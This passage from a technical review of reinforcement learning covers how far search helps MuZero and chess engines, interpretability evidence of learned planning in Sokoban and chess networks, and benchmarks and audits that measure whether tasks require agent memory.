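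One study compared a model's predicted rewards for sequences of actions with the actual rewards from the environment. When the agent followed its usual behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons but less accurate over longer ones. The errors were also larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. This is a serious problem for planning, because search improves a policy by finding good actions that the policy neglects. If the model is wrong about those actions, a longer search may not find them.

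To test how much the policy network's suggestions matter, He and colleagues ran the search with them and then with all actions equally likely. They estimated returns by random play inside the model, so that a good value network couldn't hide the model's errors. Without the suggestions, search with the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

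With those suggestions, search beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than search with the true rules did. It never beat the policy network in Breakout. The policy network seems to help partly by keeping the search among actions that the model predicts well. If so, MuZero's planner should have trouble when a small change to the environment makes an unusual action the right one. Other researchers have tested this prediction.

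In all three tasks, full MuZero, with its value network, did substantially better throughout training than its policy network alone, whereas search brought only small gains in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks. Jinke He and colleagues point out that search would also add little if the policy network were already optimal. A small drop in performance when search is switched off therefore can't show whether the policy had no room for improvement or the planner was too inaccurate to improve it.

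In most of these tasks, errors in the model weren't the main reason that extra search added so little. When Hamrick and colleagues gave their trained agents the real simulator on every task except Go, the median gain over the baseline was only about two percentage points, even with 625 simulations per move. Ms. Pacman's score more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed when the ghosts would stop being edible, which the agent couldn't otherwise see.

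The value network can also limit how much search helps. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at each depth and ignores the policy network. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator. In Sokoban, choosing the move with the highest estimated value performed much worse than following the policy network, probably because the value network had seen few of the positions that follow bad moves. A small gain from search with the true rules therefore does not prove that a better planner would gain little.

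MuZero's model predicts some games more accurately than others. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained an extra network to turn hidden states back into boards and screens, to show what the model predicted. In 9x9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the predicted boards stayed close to the real ones for many moves, though they gradually blurred. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball often blurred or vanished.

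The same pattern appeared when Guei and colleagues gave the trained agents more simulations per move. The agents kept improving at Go and Gomoku, but they got worse at Breakout and Ms. Pacman once the search reached thousands of simulations. In those two Atari games, the model's errors may be hiding some of the benefit of search. More search made no difference in Pong because the agent already had the best possible score.

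### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of how much a network can learn from a planner, because it has too many positions for a lookup table and its strongest programs rely on search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish 16, which they describe as the strongest chess engine at the time.

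The training data for "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. For each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This gave about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict the estimates from the position and the move. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the best without simulating any replies. Stockfish did all the search beforehand, when it labeled the training data.

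The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Its rating depended on its opponents, and against other programs on Lichess it was 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish used to train it. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Those ratings come from a separate list, so subtracting 2895 from them doesn't measure the gap in strength.

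Ruoss and colleagues therefore also ran a tournament in which the programs played one another. It included Leela and AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, which has the rules of the game built in. Both use a tree search guided by a policy network and a value network, and both also played with each network alone:

| Program | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
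| Leela, 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Leela, value network only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, policy network only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, policy network only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Transformer without search | 2299 | 95.4% |

The transformer is rated 412 points below its teacher, so by the usual formula for these ratings it should score about 9% of the points in a match between them. Removing search lowers Leela's rating by at least 440 points and AlphaZero's by at least 478. Decision-time search therefore still improves play at this level, even though a policy without it can beat almost any human.

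How much search appears to help depends on the test. The transformer scores 95.4% on puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with search, but it is 171 points behind in the tournament. A benchmark made only of these puzzles would therefore miss most of the difference between the two systems. *Stop Regressing* (2024) had already reported that a network of this kind could close the puzzle gap with AlphaZero's search if training spread each target over neighbouring values.

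Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with search. The transformer receives the current position without the earlier moves, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The engines in the tournament do have this information. The repetition rule requires a little memory in a game that seems fully observable, and Ruoss and colleagues needed a workaround for it.

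The training method may also limit these networks. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that represents each of the board's 64 squares separately, and trained a version of it on games that an engine played against itself using search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) argues that such games are poor training for a network that plays without search, because the weaker player makes different moves and so reaches different positions. It proposes training the network further on its own games, with the results as the reward. If that works, part of the gap is due to the training method rather than to a limit on what a network can do without search.

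Better networks don't necessarily make search less useful, because they also improve the engines that search. Monroe and colleagues report that their design added more than 100 rating points to Leela with search switched on. The September 2026 paper *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* measured the effect of search on a single network. On the paper's own rating scale, the policy network scored 1,658 alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search still added 137 points.

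## Evidence of planning inside networks trained without a planner

Researchers have begun to inspect trained networks directly to find out whether they plan internally without built-in search. The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban agents trained by model-free methods, with no planner at any stage.

### A network that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. It can't pull a box, so some moves are irreversible. A box pushed into a corner is stuck because the agent can't get behind it, and the level is lost unless the corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to spot, such as leaving a box in a narrow corridor, where it may cut the agent off from the remaining boxes.

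Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case. But the usual benchmark levels have only four boxes and at most 64 free squares. A level with 40 free squares has about 3.3 million arrangements of the boxes and the agent, few enough for a computer to search exhaustively.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) examines whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in Sokoban. The network, called the DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), is an LSTM whose memory has the same layout as the board. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The main version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so a computation can continue over several moves.

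After training on 900,000 levels, the DRC solved 99% of unseen levels. A ResNet with about 25 times as many parameters but no recurrent memory solved 96%, and a plain convolutional network solved 92%. The DRC had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its score fell by just 3.5 points on levels with seven.

Guez and colleagues also made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This gave it more time to compute but no new information, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. An ordinary LSTM, without the board-shaped memory, didn't improve. Extra time would help a planner, but it might also help a network that needs several steps of computation to spread information across the board.

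### Reading a plan from the activations

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC on the same set of levels and looked for plans in its memory. They required three things of a planning agent: it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They guessed that a Sokoban planner would keep track of two facts about each square:

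- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it

Either can also be "never". These facts describe what the agent will do later, so an observer can fill them in only after the episode ends.

Bush and colleagues tested whether the network represented the two facts in advance by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on its activations. Each probe received only the 32 activations for one square in one layer. These probes predicted both facts far better than similar probes trained on the board itself.

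Together, the predictions for all the squares map the agent's intended route, and Bush and colleagues could watch this map change from tick to tick. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a short corridor to the nearest target. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the agent couldn't have got round it to push it the rest of the way. Over the next few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that worked. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, much like a bidirectional search.

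These examples come from levels that Bush and colleagues designed to make plans easy to see, but a broader test over 1,000 episodes gave similar results. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from waiting only once the probes could read the two facts well.

### Changing the plan

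A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information it finds. For example, if a network's activations record only where the walls, boxes and targets are, a probe might learn to work out the route itself in a level with one obvious route. Bush and colleagues made this less likely by using very small probes and comparing them with probes on the raw board, but a successful prediction is still only a correlation. If researchers write a different plan into the activations and the agent follows it, the agent's behaviour must depend on what they changed.

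Bush and colleagues did this in 200 levels where the agent could walk either a short route or a long one, and in another 200 where it could push a box along either. The agent normally took the short route. They marked the squares on that route as "never" and marked the first step of the long one with its direction, using the patterns their probes had learned. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random patterns of similar strength. These are the percentages of successful interventions:

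| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random pattern | Box's route | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so the evidence is the difference between the columns. Bush and colleagues also had to reapply the "never" marks at every step, so a single edit might not have been enough to keep the agent off the short route. But they specified only the first step of the long route, and the agent found the rest itself, as one would expect if it were planning around a blocked path.

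### How the network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the procedure from the network's weights. The DRC's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels, which they called path channels, carry parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

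Suppose a box is several squares to the left of its target. The network first marks "push right" near the box and near the target. It then extends both marks with small sets of weights called plan extension kernels. One kernel copies the mark to the next square on the right, and another copies it to the next square on the left, until the two segments meet. Other kernels let the path turn, but their weights are smaller, so the path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

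A wall produces a negative value. The same kernels carry this value back along the path and erase the path's last few steps, so that an alternative can grow from an earlier square. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in a level where the plan ran into a dead end and then backed out. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the plan no longer backed out and instead continued through the wall.

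If two routes leave the same square in different directions, their channels suppress each other until one wins. The values don't record how long each route is, but a shorter route usually wins because it connects the box to the target first. This comparison is crude, but the network predicts where pushes lead, develops several options and discards those that fail, so it is reasonable to call this planning. The kernels also contain part of a world model, which, unlike the models in the theorems about general agents, has been shown to help choose actions.

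The plan affects how often the agent solves levels. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the agent's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The main analysis covers one network, but they found the same kinds of kernels in four others trained from different starting points.

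They also compared their channels with earlier probes by using each to make the agent take a different action:

| What they changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movement | 86.3 |
| Probe patterns for box movement | 82.5 |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2 |
| Probe patterns for agent movement | 20.7 |
| Channels that collect the next action | 99.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the probes' lower scores to the weight that probes give to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The last row shows that interventions can also give misleading evidence. The channels that most easily changed the agent's behaviour hold only its next action, and an agent with no plan would have similar channels. A convincing case for planning therefore needs activations that predict events many steps away and that change what the agent does when they are altered. The box channels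 meet both conditions, with some predicting pushes more than ten steps ahead.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess networks are larger and play a game people know is difficult, but the evidence that they plan is less complete. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero looks ahead when its tree search is switched off. This network was trained with a planner, because it learned from the results of a tree search, as MuZero's does.

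In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who finds the knight move by looking ahead has to consider h4 before anything happens there. The researchers therefore tested whether the network's activations for the square of the third move affected its choice of the first move. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied the activations for one square into the run on the original board, and measured the effect on the correct move.

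Across all the puzzles, copying the activations for the third move's square in one of the later layers was enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct move to 13%. Copying those for other squares had far less effect, except for the first move's square and the altered square. Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting a single number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, had a similarly large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

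This evidence comes from selected positions. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it did not. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Following one line of play is also not enough for planning, which involves comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

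The network doesn't always play the move it finds by looking ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the network was still looking ahead. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the last layers shifted the choice towards safer ones. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted that shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. A wrong answer on a planning benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a network can't look ahead.

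### Routes prepared in memory

Behaviour that looks like planning can also come from something simpler. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes model-free recurrent agents in a foraging game that return to places they have visited and explore where they are uncertain, as researchers would expect from agents that use a model. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found that a transformer's behaviour also looked like planning, but inspecting the network suggested a different explanation.

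The study examined in-context reinforcement learning, in which a network adapts to a new task from a record of experience in its input, without changing its weights. The transformer received its current location and a record of exploration in an unfamiliar maze, then had to choose a move. It was trained on examples of optimal moves, so it didn't have to discover good routes by trial and error. Some mazes were open five-by-five grids, and others were branching trees, which had 127 locations at test time. Every location had a new appearance in each test maze.

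In the grids, the transformer usually performed almost optimally after seeing the reward once. It took shortcuts that weren't in its record in more than 60% of simulations, compared with 2% for chance. Yet it didn't seem to trace a route when it chose a move. Tracing one would have required its memories of the locations between itself and the reward, but it still chose correctly when Fang and Rajan blocked access to those memories as it chose. It also didn't appear to follow learned values, the way a standard model-free agent would. In the trees, Fang and Rajan could decode a reliable estimate of future reward only within two or three steps of the goal.

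In the grids, the transformer appears to place the locations on a map, calculate the direction of the reward and move that way. This works because the grids have no internal walls. In the trees, it links the recorded steps backward from the reward and marks the locations on the path between the reward and the root. If its current location is marked, it takes the branch toward the reward. Otherwise it heads for the root, which is nearly always right because the correct move is away from the root at only six of the 127 locations.

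Both methods do most of the computation within the stored memories, leaving only a simple decision at the end. The method for trees partly resembles planning, since it joins steps into a path. But there is only one direct path between any two points in a tree, and in an open grid any move towards the reward is a good one, so the network doesn't need to compare routes in either maze. It might have learned a different method if the grids had contained walls or the trees had contained loops. Fang and Rajan accept that similar training could lead to more typical planning in other settings.

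### What a planning network shows about its task

The Sokoban results show that training on the game can produce planning, but not that a good score requires it. This network depends on its path channels, but a network that had learned another method might not have any.

Guez and colleagues trained a small DRC, with one layer and one tick, to filter out easy levels when building their medium-difficulty set. They wiped its memory before every move, but this reactive policy still solved about 95% of the standard levels. Most of these levels therefore require neither a plan carried from one move to the next nor a long series of ticks. This fits MuZero's success on most Sokoban puzzles with search switched off.

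Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning even in a ResNet that plays Sokoban without recurrent memory, so the small DRC may also plan within a single move. Nobody has shown how much of the small DRC's 95% score comes from planning and how much from rules such as "keep boxes out of corners". The medium levels are a better test because Guez and colleagues kept only those that the small policy failed ten times, but some other simple policy might still solve them.

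### The same network with few levels or many

Both groups that looked inside the DRC used networks trained on the large set of levels, so their results can't show whether the variety of levels caused the planning. Researchers could test this by training the same network for equally long on 1,000, 10,000 and 900,000 levels and looking for plans in each version. If variety is the cause, plans should appear, or have more influence on behaviour, as the number of levels grows.

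Guez and colleagues trained networks on sets of those three sizes but compared only their scores. With 10,000 training levels, the main DRC solved 6.5 percentage points fewer unseen levels than training levels, and the version with one layer and one tick solved 33.5 points fewer. Bush and colleagues examined the DRC at different stages of training, as well as other network designs and a second game, but left the effect of the training environment to future work. No one appears to have published a study that combines the two approaches.

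Such a study would have to separate the effects of variety and poor training. Networks that Guez and colleagues trained on 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of those levels, probably because they had fewer easy ones to learn from. If these networks didn't plan, the reason might be that they had learned too little. Researchers could compare networks with equal training scores, or train them to copy an expert so that they wouldn't have to find the solutions themselves.

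Memorised routes are another problem, because a probe could decode them from the activations as easily as it could decode plans. The tests would need unseen levels, or familiar ones with a new wall across the usual route. Unlike a network that has memorised the level, one that plans should redraw its route around the wall, as Bush and colleagues' DRC did in several examples.

If plans also appeared after training on only 1,000 levels, variety could still matter, because a single Sokoban level can contain millions of positions, and an agent that makes mistakes will see many of them. Network size may also matter. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that, in one family of language models, larger models plan more and that they learn to plan sooner on common tasks. A study that varied the number of levels for only one small network could therefore find no planning and miss an effect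 that would appear in a larger network.

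## Comparing agents with and without memory

Removing an agent's memory is simpler than searching its network for a plan. Researchers can train a recurrent policy and a reactive one under matched conditions and measure the memory gap, the difference in their returns. This gap isn't conclusive evidence of whether the task requires memory, because it also depends on how well each network trains. The agent with memory can do better on a task that doesn't require it, or no better on one that does.

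### When hidden information doesn't call for memory

Partial observability alone doesn't create a need for memory. The agent must also have had a chance to observe or work out the missing information earlier, and the information must affect which action is best. Both conditions hold in the one-lane cue maze, where a sign at the start shows whether the reward is in the north or south arm. Three changes to the maze would each leave the agent with nothing to gain from memory:

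- Both arms pay the same reward. The agent still can't see the sign from the junction, but it no longer matters which way it turns.
- A copy of the sign stands at the junction. The agent can read it just before it turns.
- There is no sign. The agent never learns where the reward is, so it has nothing useful to remember.

In the maze without a sign, the missing information lowers the best expected return from 4 to 1.95, and memory can't recover any of the difference.

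Tao and colleagues classify Procgen as partially observable and call it an extreme example of a benchmark that changes between episodes. But recurrent and reactive policies score about the same on its default games, so a Procgen score is evidence about memory only if the agent played one of the variants that require memory.

### Giving the agent what it can't see

Researchers can also test whether hidden information matters by revealing it to an agent. Tao and colleagues call an environment memory improvable if agents with more state information outperform agents with less, other things being roughly equal. An agent with a good memory should perform between a memoryless agent given the ordinary observations and an agent given more information.

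The result depends on what the ceiling agent can see. In a version of Battleship, the agent fires at squares on a grid until it has sunk every ship, and observes only whether its last shot hit. A ceiling agent might see a chart of all its earlier hits and misses, which a perfect memory would provide. If it also saw the ships themselves, no agent relying on memory could match it. If the ceiling agent sees everything, even the maze without a sign counts as memory improvable, because the return rises from 1.95 to 4. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that full information often sets a ceiling no agent can reach.

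They collected memory-improvable tasks into a benchmark called POBAX:

| Task | What the agent observes | What the ceiling agent has |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | The sign, at the start only | The sign at every step |
| RockSample | Its position and the latest rock test | The latest test result for every rock |
| Battleship | Its last shot and whether it hit | An optimal strategy based on all earlier shots |
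| Walker and HalfCheetah | Velocities only | Positions and velocities |
| Two grid mazes | The six cells in front of it | The whole map, centred on the agent |
| Visual Ant and HalfCheetah | A single picture | Exact positions and velocities |
| Crafter, a survival game | The scene without its inventory | The inventory as well |

Tao and colleagues trained three agents with memory on these tasks, with 30 runs each. One was PPO with a recurrent network, another added a training objective for hidden state, and the third was PPO with a transformer. All three beat the memoryless agent but fell short of the ceiling. This result is better evidence than the ceiling alone because it shows that agents can recover some of the missing information from what they have seen.

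The benchmark excludes a third, larger maze. Its reward was so hard to find that all three agents struggled with exploration, so comparing them there would have revealed little about memory.

### When recurrence helps for another reason

A recurrent network may outperform a feed-forward one, which has no memory, even when both see the full state. Tao and colleagues found signs of this in simulated robots. More often than not, recurrent agents that saw only part of the robot's state did better than memoryless agents that saw all of it. In Ant and Walker, for example, recurrent agents given only positions outperformed memoryless agents given both positions and velocities. An agent that sees the full state doesn't need memory, so the recurrent network must have had some other advantage in training. The performance gap between agents with and without memory on these tasks would include that advantage.

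Tao and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they built POBAX. For RockSample and the velocity-only robots, they gave the ceiling agent a recurrent network as well as extra information, because the network improved its performance. The floor agent had neither. In Crafter, they used a transformer for the ceiling agent. The performance gap between the floor and ceiling agents on these tasks therefore reflects a difference in networks as well as in information. Training a recurrent agent with and without the extra information would separate the two effects.

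In RockSample, the recurrent network may have helped by remembering. The agent is a rover that has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, and it can test any rock from a distance. The test is correct with probability

½ (1 + 2^(−d/d_max))

where d is the distance to the rock and d_max is the greatest distance possible. An agent next to a rock can rely on the test, but from the far end of the map it is wrong a quarter of the time. The ceiling agent sees only the latest result for each rock. If it tests a rock twice from the same distance and gets "good" and then "bad", the latest result suggests a bad rock, while the two together leave the matter open. A memory that combined several tests could therefore do better than what Tao and colleagues call perfect memory.

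Training settings can also hide the benefit of memory. Tao and colleagues got better results in one maze by running 256 copies of it in parallel instead of 64, and in velocity-only Walker by widening the network. Memory hadn't appeared to help in Battleship in an earlier benchmark, POPGym, but their own agents did benefit from it in that game. They attribute differences like this to POPGym's settings, since many such studies didn't tune theirs.

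### An audit of 37 cooperative tasks

The largest comparison of this kind, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), examined whether popular benchmarks for teams of agents require memory. In the standard formal model of such a team, the Dec-POMDP, each agent acts on its own observations and all agents share one reward. An agent may need memory to infer the state of the environment, what its teammates know, or both.

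They trained recurrent and feed-forward policies on 37 scenarios, with ten random seeds per configuration, and tuned the settings for most scenarios separately. They used two versions of PPO. In IPPO, each agent learns from its own estimates of future reward, while MAPPO uses information about the whole team to make those estimates during training. For each matched pair of runs, they calculated

Δ = J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward)

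where J is the average return in evaluation. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results, then indicated whether the median difference was above zero at the 5% level.

The scenarios came from seven suites. MPE has simple agents that move around a plane, and SMAX recreates the StarCraft battles, with fixed maps in V1 and varied armies and starting positions in V2. In MaBrax, several agents each control part of one robot. Hanabi is a card game, and Overcooked puts two cooks in a shared kitchen. The table gives the number of scenarios in which memory improved the return, followed by the number that passed three tests of how teammates' behaviour was related:

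| Suite | Scenarios | Memory improved return | Teammate's information predicts actions | Simultaneous coordination | Coordination over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
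| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory improved the return in 16 of 37 scenarios (43%). Excluding Overcooked V1, where memory would not be expected to help because the environment is fully observable, it improved the return in 16 of 32. This proportion still depends on how many scenarios each suite contributes, because memory helped in every MPE and SMAX scenario and in no Overcooked scenario. The single improvement in MaBrax could also be due to chance, since five tests at the 5% level have about a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

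In Overcooked, recurrence often lowered scores. The median difference (recurrent minus feed-forward) was −220 in one V1 kitchen and negative in nine of the 11 V2 scenarios. A recurrent network could match a feed-forward one by ignoring its memory, so its lower score must come from training. In V2, which hides some information from each cook, memory might therefore help, but the difficulty of training a recurrent network could cancel out the benefit.

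### What the information measures pick up

Tessera and colleagues also measured what the agents' actions depended on, using entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a variable. Mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is how much learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. In the formulas, O is an agent's current observation, A is its action, and M is its history, either as a recurrent network's internal state or as a window of past observations. The symbol τ is an agent's record of past observations and actions, and i and j are two teammates.

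- History–action relevance is I(M; A | O) / H(A | O). It is the share of the remaining uncertainty about an action that the agent's history removes once the current observation is known.
- Observation–action relevance is I(O; A) / H(A), the share of all uncertainty about an action that the current observation removes.
- Private information flow is I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ). It measures whether agent i's information helps predict agent j's action, given everything j has observed.
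- Action–action coupling is I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | Oᵢ, Oⱼ). It detects actions that go together at the same moment beyond what the two observations explain.
- Directed action information is I(τᵢ; Aⱼ | τⱼ) / H(Aⱼ | τⱼ), with the top and bottom each averaged over the episode. It measures whether i's past helps predict what j does next.

An agent that has solved the cue maze takes ten steps east, then turns north or south according to the sign it remembers. At the junction, the current observation leaves one bit of uncertainty about the action, and the agent's history removes all of it, so the agent's history–action relevance is 1. Its observation–action relevance is also high, at 0.83, because the current observation fully predicts the ten steps east. Tessera and colleagues treat high observation–action relevance as a sign of nearly reactive behaviour, but in this maze the one action that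 depends on memory roughly doubles the return.

Estimates of mutual information from limited data can be above zero even when two variables are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated the measures, and counted a result only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. History–action relevance exceeded that average in all 37 scenarios. They conclude that every trained policy depended on history to some degree, although this dependence raised the return in fewer than half the scenarios.

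The evidence that history influenced actions in all 37 is weaker than it looks. A feed-forward policy's action can't depend on history once the current observation is fixed, so the true influence of history is zero for such a policy. Yet in MaBrax's Ant task, the estimate was 0.46 for feed-forward IPPO and only 0.02 for the recurrent version. In a fully observable Overcooked kitchen, it was 0.17 for the feed-forward policy. One likely reason is that the estimator treats similar observations as identical, and history helps tell them apart. Shuffling doesn't correct for this, because it also breaks the link between actions and current observations.

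Private information flow has a more basic problem, which is that its true value is zero for every policy. Each agent in the study chooses its action from its own record and randomises independently of the others, so once agent j's record and observation are known, agent i's add no information about j's action. The positive results in 26 scenarios must therefore come from estimation error. They may still reflect something real, since the pass rate rose from one of five kitchens in Overcooked V1 to nine of 11 in V2, where the designers deliberately hid information from teammates.

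Neither problem changes the count of 16, because history–action relevance passed in every case and only the return test decided the result. Tessera and colleagues warn that the measures describe learned behaviour under particular algorithms, and that readers should treat borderline cases with caution.

A stronger dependence on history also doesn't mean a larger benefit from memory. Of the three MPE tasks, Simple Spread had the highest history–action relevance but the smallest memory gap, at 2.5 points. Simple Reference had the lowest relevance and a gap of 6.5 points. These gaps are only roughly comparable because the tasks score returns differently.

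### Counting steps in StarCraft battles

A recurrent network can count elapsed steps, while a feed-forward network can't unless its observation includes the time. In some tasks, counting may be all that memory contributes. If a unit should advance for ten steps and then retreat, a recurrent policy can time the retreat without inferring anything about the enemy. Its return will be higher than a feed-forward policy's and its actions will depend on its history, so it meets both of Tessera and colleagues' conditions for benefiting from memory.

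This is a plausible explanation for part of the gap in SMAX V1, which recreates some of the StarCraft maps where Ellis and colleagues trained open-loop policies on little more than the timestep:

| Map | Best open-loop policies in the original game | Memory gap in SMAX V1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | No clear difference from policies with observations | 1.24 |
| 3s5z | No clear difference from policies with observations | 1.17 |
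| 5m_vs_6m | No good policy found | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | No good policy found | 0.34 |
| 6h_vs_8z | No good policy found | 0.17 |

The gap is largest on the maps where knowing the time is enough to play well. If memory mainly served to infer what the enemy was doing out of sight, the gap should be smallest on those maps. But five maps are a small sample, and SMAX doesn't run the original game. The last three maps may also have smaller gaps because they are harder, so both kinds of agent score poorly. Adding a step counter to the feed-forward agent's observations would directly test whether memory helps mainly by tracking time.

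Open-loop policies no longer work in SMAX V2, so counting timesteps can't fully explain the results there. Recurrent policies still did better than memoryless ones in all three scenarios, by 0.21 to 0.46. They may use memory to track enemies, but counting timesteps could still help a policy that also responds to its observations.

### Why Hanabi shows no gap

In the 2026 audit, recurrent policies outscored memoryless ones in two-player Hanabi by a median of only 0.28 points out of a possible 25, which wasn't significant. Hanabi still seems like a natural test of memory, because players see each other's cards but not their own and have to work out what they hold from clues, which may matter several turns after a teammate gives them.

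Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, also found almost equal scores for agents with and without memory. They concluded that an agent can solve this version of the game with no notion of history. One possible reason they mention is that the agents could see the entire discard pile, so they didn't have to remember which cards were gone.

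The 2026 audit instead attributes the lack of a gap between agents with and without memory to the algorithms, which failed to make good use of their recurrent networks. This reading seems safer. Equal scores show that memory is unnecessary only if the feed-forward policy plays about as well as any policy could. If both policies fall well short of that, another training method might produce a better recurrent policy. Bakker's simpler recurrent network likewise failed to use memory in long T-mazes, which require it.

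To help settle the matter, researchers could run a test like Tao and colleagues', giving a feed-forward agent a record of all earlier clues and plays. A higher score would mean the history contains useful information that the recurrent policies weren't using. If the score stayed the same, poor training might still be the cause, but the case for memory would be weaker.

The information measures don't establish whether a task requires memory. In the 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues measured how strongly a recurrent network's internal state was related to its actions. The relation was about a third of its maximum strength in both Hanabi and SMAX's version of SMACv2, yet memory clearly improved the return only in SMACv2. The internal state also contains information about the current observation, so a relation of this strength needn't involve memory.

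### Partners who learn the same habits

Teammates' future actions are also hidden, but agents may not need memory to predict them. Agents that train together can learn each other's habits, which researchers call conventions, and then have nothing to infer during an episode.

Tessera and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple Prediction Game. At each step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions. For comparison, they also trained blind agents, which observed nothing at all, not even their own past actions or the time. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed fixed rules:

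| Agent | Score with original partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

A blind feed-forward agent's input never changes, so it chooses from the same probabilities at every step. It still scored 9.23, because agents that nearly always choose the same action are easy to predict. With unfamiliar partners, all four kinds of agent lost about half their score or more, including those with memory and observations. The recurrent agents could have used their memory to learn about a partner during the episode, but their training gave them no incentive to do so.

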